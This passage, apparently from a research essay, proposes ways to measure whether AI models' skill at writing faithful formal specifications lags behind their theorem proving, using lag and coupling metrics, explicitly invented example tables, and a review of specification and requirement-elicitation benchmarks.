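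If *P* first reaches a threshold *θ* at time *t*_P(*θ*), and *S* first reaches it at *t*_S(*θ*), the lag is

*L*(*θ*) = *t*_S(*θ*) − *t*_P(*θ*).

The figures in this table are invented.

| Start of year | Statements proved (*P*) | Faithful specifications (*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 85% |

If progress is steady within each year, proving reaches 80% in the middle of year 2 and specification in the middle of year 3, a lag of 12 months. At 60%, the lag is four months, and at 45%, specification reaches the threshold first. A single threshold could therefore support either side, so researchers should choose several before they see the results.

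Coupling is the change in *S* per unit of change in *P* between matched checkpoints, which are saved versions of one model that differ only in their training. These figures are also invented.

| Checkpoint | Statements proved (*P*) | Faithful specifications (*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 40% |
| After mathematics training | 60% | 52% |
| Control, after the same amount of training on other data | 35% | 49% |

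Compared with the control, the mathematics copy shows a coupling of (52 − 49) / (60 − 35) = 0.12. It gained 12 points in specification and 30 in proving over the starting model, which would give a coupling of 12/30 = 0.40. That figure is too high because the control gained nine points in specification without any mathematics.

The ratio becomes unstable when proving barely improves, which could happen with training on numerical answers because it teaches no Lean. Researchers could report the ratio only when proving improves by at least ten points over the control, and otherwise report just the change in specification.

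### Results that would decide each claim

The thresholds below are suggestions.

| Claim | Would refute it | Would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | *S* reaches both 80% and 95% less than six months after *P* | *S* reaches either level more than a year after *P* |
| Weak coupling | Coupling above 0.5 compared with a control | Coupling below 0.2 compared with a control |
| Remainder | Before people rely on proofs of statements they haven't read, ordinary models make no more specification errors than an expert whose work a second expert reviews | Over two generations of models, proof failures halve each time but specification errors fall by less than a quarter in total, while a directly trained model does clearly better |

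Funders usually need at least a year to choose projects and get results, so a shorter lag could close before their money had any effect. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so a lag under six months may reflect release dates more than a difference in skill. A model becomes useful for drafting at roughly the 80% level, and at around 95% people may be tempted to stop checking each draft.

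Suppose proving and specification both start at 40%, and mathematics training raises proving to 90%. With a coupling of 0.5, specification would gain half as much as proving and reach 65%. With a coupling of 0.2, it would reach 50%, and other training would have to supply the other four fifths of the gain needed to match proving.

Distinguishing a coupling of 0.12 from one of 0.5 takes a large benchmark. With one attempt at each of VERINA's 189 problems, the margin of error on the difference between two copies' specification scores is about ten points if their results are independent. If proving improves by 25 points, the margin on the coupling is about 10/25 = 0.4, which is too wide. Cutting it to 0.1 would take 16 times as many problems, or about 3,000. Comparing the copies problem by problem and allowing several attempts at each would reduce that number.

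The remainder claim needs a definition of when the gap starts to matter. A reasonable one is when people rely on proofs whose statements nobody has read. Code may already be close to that point. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that AI systems write code faster than people can review it and that many developers accept it with little or no review.

Expert work with a second review is a sensible standard for specifications because few projects have anything better, but it may be too low for a large system. If each of 50 component specifications has a 99% chance of being faithful, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are faithful is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%. Raising that to 95% would require each specification to have about a 99.9% chance of being faithful. A benchmark score of 95% could therefore refute the lag claim and leave the remainder claim open.

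Evidence for the remainder claim should cover two generations of models, because results from a single generation may reflect one developer's choice of training data. It should also include a model trained directly on writing specifications, because the gap justifies funding such training only if training can close it.

Outsiders who can't run training experiments could use a method from Ren, Basart and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each model, then measured how closely the models' ranking on a safety benchmark matched their capability ranking. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and *Safetywashing* counts anything below 40% as low. If specification scores correlated with capability at 67.5% or more, that would be some evidence that ordinary progress also improves models' ability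 to write specifications.

Researchers would also need to report how much *S* rises for a given rise in capability, because a correlation does not show how fast a skill improves. On FormalTCS, a benchmark of recent theorems from theoretical computer science, the eight models' statement and proof scores have a rank correlation of 0.98, yet every model scores at least twice as high on proofs.

### What a fair test needs

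The problems should be newer than the training data of every model in the comparison. Agarwal and colleagues describe a semi-automatic pipeline that can keep supplying them by turning new Codeforces problems and hacks into specification tasks. A model writes the code that converts each test case into Verus values, and the pipeline accepts the code only if converting the values back reproduces the original text exactly. New problems may be harder or easier than old ones, so measuring a lag over several years requires rerunning the older models on the new problems. This is easiest with open-weight models, because companies withdraw their older products.

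The scoring should not depend on one model's judgement. Hidden test cases can settle many programming problems, and Lean can settle some disputes about theorems. The remaining cases could be scored as in *ReForm* (2025), where two Lean experts independently compared each formal statement with its source and had to explain any mismatch in writing. If they disagreed, a third expert decided.

Human labels also need checking. When Zhang and colleagues had people review 69 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 had rejected, pairs of reviewers agreed on 70% to 75% of them. Much of that agreement could be chance, because Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.12 to 0.27.

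Experts can also miss the same fault. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification for finding the elements common to two arrays, which expert reviewers had labelled strong. It required every element of the result to appear in both arrays and ruled out repeats, but an empty result satisfied it even when the arrays had elements in common. An automated test found the fault. Proving a specification equivalent to a reference can miss faults too. Later attempts to prove programs correct led Sosso and colleagues to errors in specifications that had passed that check.

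People should attempt the same problems, because without a human score nobody can tell whether 70% is poor or excellent. The people who wrote CLEVER's references got only about half of them right, so a 95% threshold on that benchmark would hold a model to a much higher standard than they met. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) shows how to collect such scores. Students trained in the B-Method, a formal specification language and method, wrote specifications in two tests, and the study compared their scores to measure how much ChatGPT helped. It also recorded how much of the AI's answer each student reused. A human baseline needs the same record, because the scores may otherwise partly reflect a model's work.

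### How a test could mislead

The highest achievable score on a benchmark may be below 100%. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 textbook statements as false or missing context. None of those has a clearly correct translation, so even a perfect model might score only 92%. On Verus-SpecBench, at least one model passed every test on at least 86% of the problems, so the highest achievable score there is at least 86%.

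Specification can appear to lag behind proof only because its scores have hit a ceiling, and a ceiling on proof scores can hide a real lag. Once models prove every problem in a set, any gain in specification seems to narrow the gap, even if harder theorems would show that proof is improving faster. Ceilings also distort coupling. If *P* rises from 98% to 99% and *S* from 80% to 90%, the coupling is 10, although both failure rates have halved.

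A judge weaker than the model it grades will reject some faithful specifications, which puts another ceiling on measured scores. The lag at any threshold above that ceiling will look infinite. A lenient judge, like the one Ospanov and colleagues tested on Herald's translations, can hide a real lag.

Unequal computing budgets favour whichever task gets more, but equal budgets can also skew the comparison, because extra attempts help more when a checker can sort them. If a model succeeds half the time on each of eight independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5⁸ ≈ 99.6%. Lean can pick out a valid proof, so users will get one about 99.6% of the time. Nothing can automatically pick out a faithful specification, so a user who receives one of the eight at random has only a 50% chance of getting a faithful one. *S* should therefore count only the specification the model submits,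 however many drafts it writes.

The information in the prompt also matters. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on TLA+, a language for describing how concurrent systems behave over time. The strongest model wrote correct specifications 16% of the time by default and 26% when the prompt gave the names the specification had to use.

Every model in that test wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+, so counting valid syntax as success would have greatly overstated the models' skill at writing specifications. The same mistake could make the coupling look stronger than it is, because Lean training teaches syntax. Comparing what share of each copy's compiling specifications are faithful would only partly solve this, since the copy with better Lean may also write compiling specifications for harder problems. It would be fairer to compare the two copies only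 on problems for which both wrote valid Lean, and to report their overall scores as well.

Passing verification can be just as misleading, so the test set should include faulty programs. Wang and colleagues also found that HoarePrompt, a method for reasoning about programs in ordinary language, was better than their C specifications at predicting whether a program met its description. Including such an informal baseline in the test would show whether formal specifications from current models catch anything that a careful reader would miss.

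### When the intent is unclear

A model that passed all these tests might still be unable to write the specifications that AI safety needs, because the tests provide a clear text, while a safety specification may require someone to decide first what is wanted.

Even small requests can be ambiguous. Lahiri gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. Both can be specified precisely, but only the user can say which is right. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) therefore defines a correct formalization as one that matches what the user meant.

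Someone who wants a chatbot that never gives harmful advice may not know exactly what counts as harmful. A lag of zero on existing benchmarks would therefore refute the worry only for translating a clear intention into logic. That still covers some valuable targets, such as the software for running language models that Donaldson wants to verify, whose intended function is already clear.

The best reply to this objection is that finding out what someone wants is also a skill that researchers can test. They can withhold part of the person's intention from a model, let it ask questions, and score how much of the withheld part it recovers.

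*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 101 website projects. The model being tested gets a brief request, such as a site for searching stocks and generating reports, and may ask one question per turn for up to 20 turns. Another language model plays the client and reveals hidden requirements when the questions address them. The simulated client and the automatic scorer both agreed substantially with people in a check against 33 real interviews.

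The best of seven models, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 used nearly all its turns but found only 13%. DeepSeek found almost half of the requirements about content and interaction, but only about 1% of those about visual style, and no model did better on style. Style preferences are subjective, like many judgements about harm, though a website's colours are a very loose proxy for safety.

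Asking the models to reason step by step made their questions more efficient but did not reliably uncover more. The share DeepSeek uncovered fell to 19%, and it ended its interviews after about six turns instead of 11. GLM-4.7's share rose from 15% to 20%. If mathematics training helps mainly by teaching models to reason at length, these results give little reason to expect it to improve their interviews. But prompting a model to reason is different from training it to reason, and newer models may do better.

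*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such questions lead to better formal specifications. Before a model wrote Lean for each of VERINA's 189 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could ask a simulated developer who had seen the reference specification up to three or up to ten questions. Claude then rewrote the task description using the answers.

Across eight set-ups, the share of correct specifications changed by −4.2 to +6.3 points, and no change was statistically significant. In one of the two best set-ups, 24 specifications became correct and 12 stopped being correct. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6.5% of the time. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the Lean and could ask up to ten questions, 19 fewer postconditions passed the soundness check. The answers may have helped, but the model lost or distorted information when it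 turned the longer description into Lean.

VERINA is also poorly suited to detecting a benefit, because its developers had already rewritten the ambiguous descriptions. Researchers could run a better test by deleting one requirement from each description, such as how to handle ties, and checking whether the model asks about it and then specifies it correctly. They could measure lag and coupling on these incomplete descriptions in the same way as on clear ones.

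Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that looks for inputs for which a model's candidate programs give different outputs, then prompts the user to pick the right one. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it shows that a person can settle an ambiguity by judging examples, without reading any logic.

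*LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) analysed conversations from industry. Its tool found every explicit requirement, but 27% of the requirements it listed were false positives. When a speaker ended a remark with "right?", the tool sometimes misclassified a description of an already automated task as a request to automate it.

Other tools look for ambiguity by formalizing the same requirement several times. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, applied this to safety requirements for dialysis machines and treated disagreement between the versions as a sign of ambiguity. *ClarifySTL* (2026) translates the competing versions back into ordinary language and asks the user about the differences. Comparing versions reveals an ambiguity only if the model interprets the requirement differently across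 attempts. If it chose the same wrong reading every time, the tool would miss the ambiguity, so researchers should also plant known ambiguities and count how many the tool misses.

All these tests work only if someone can eventually give the right answer. Where people disagree about what counts as harm, there may be no right answer for a model to find. A test can then measure whether the model finds the disputed cases and accurately explains what each choice would allow. If models did this well and the dispute continued, paying for better specification writing would not help, because people would still have to decide what they want.
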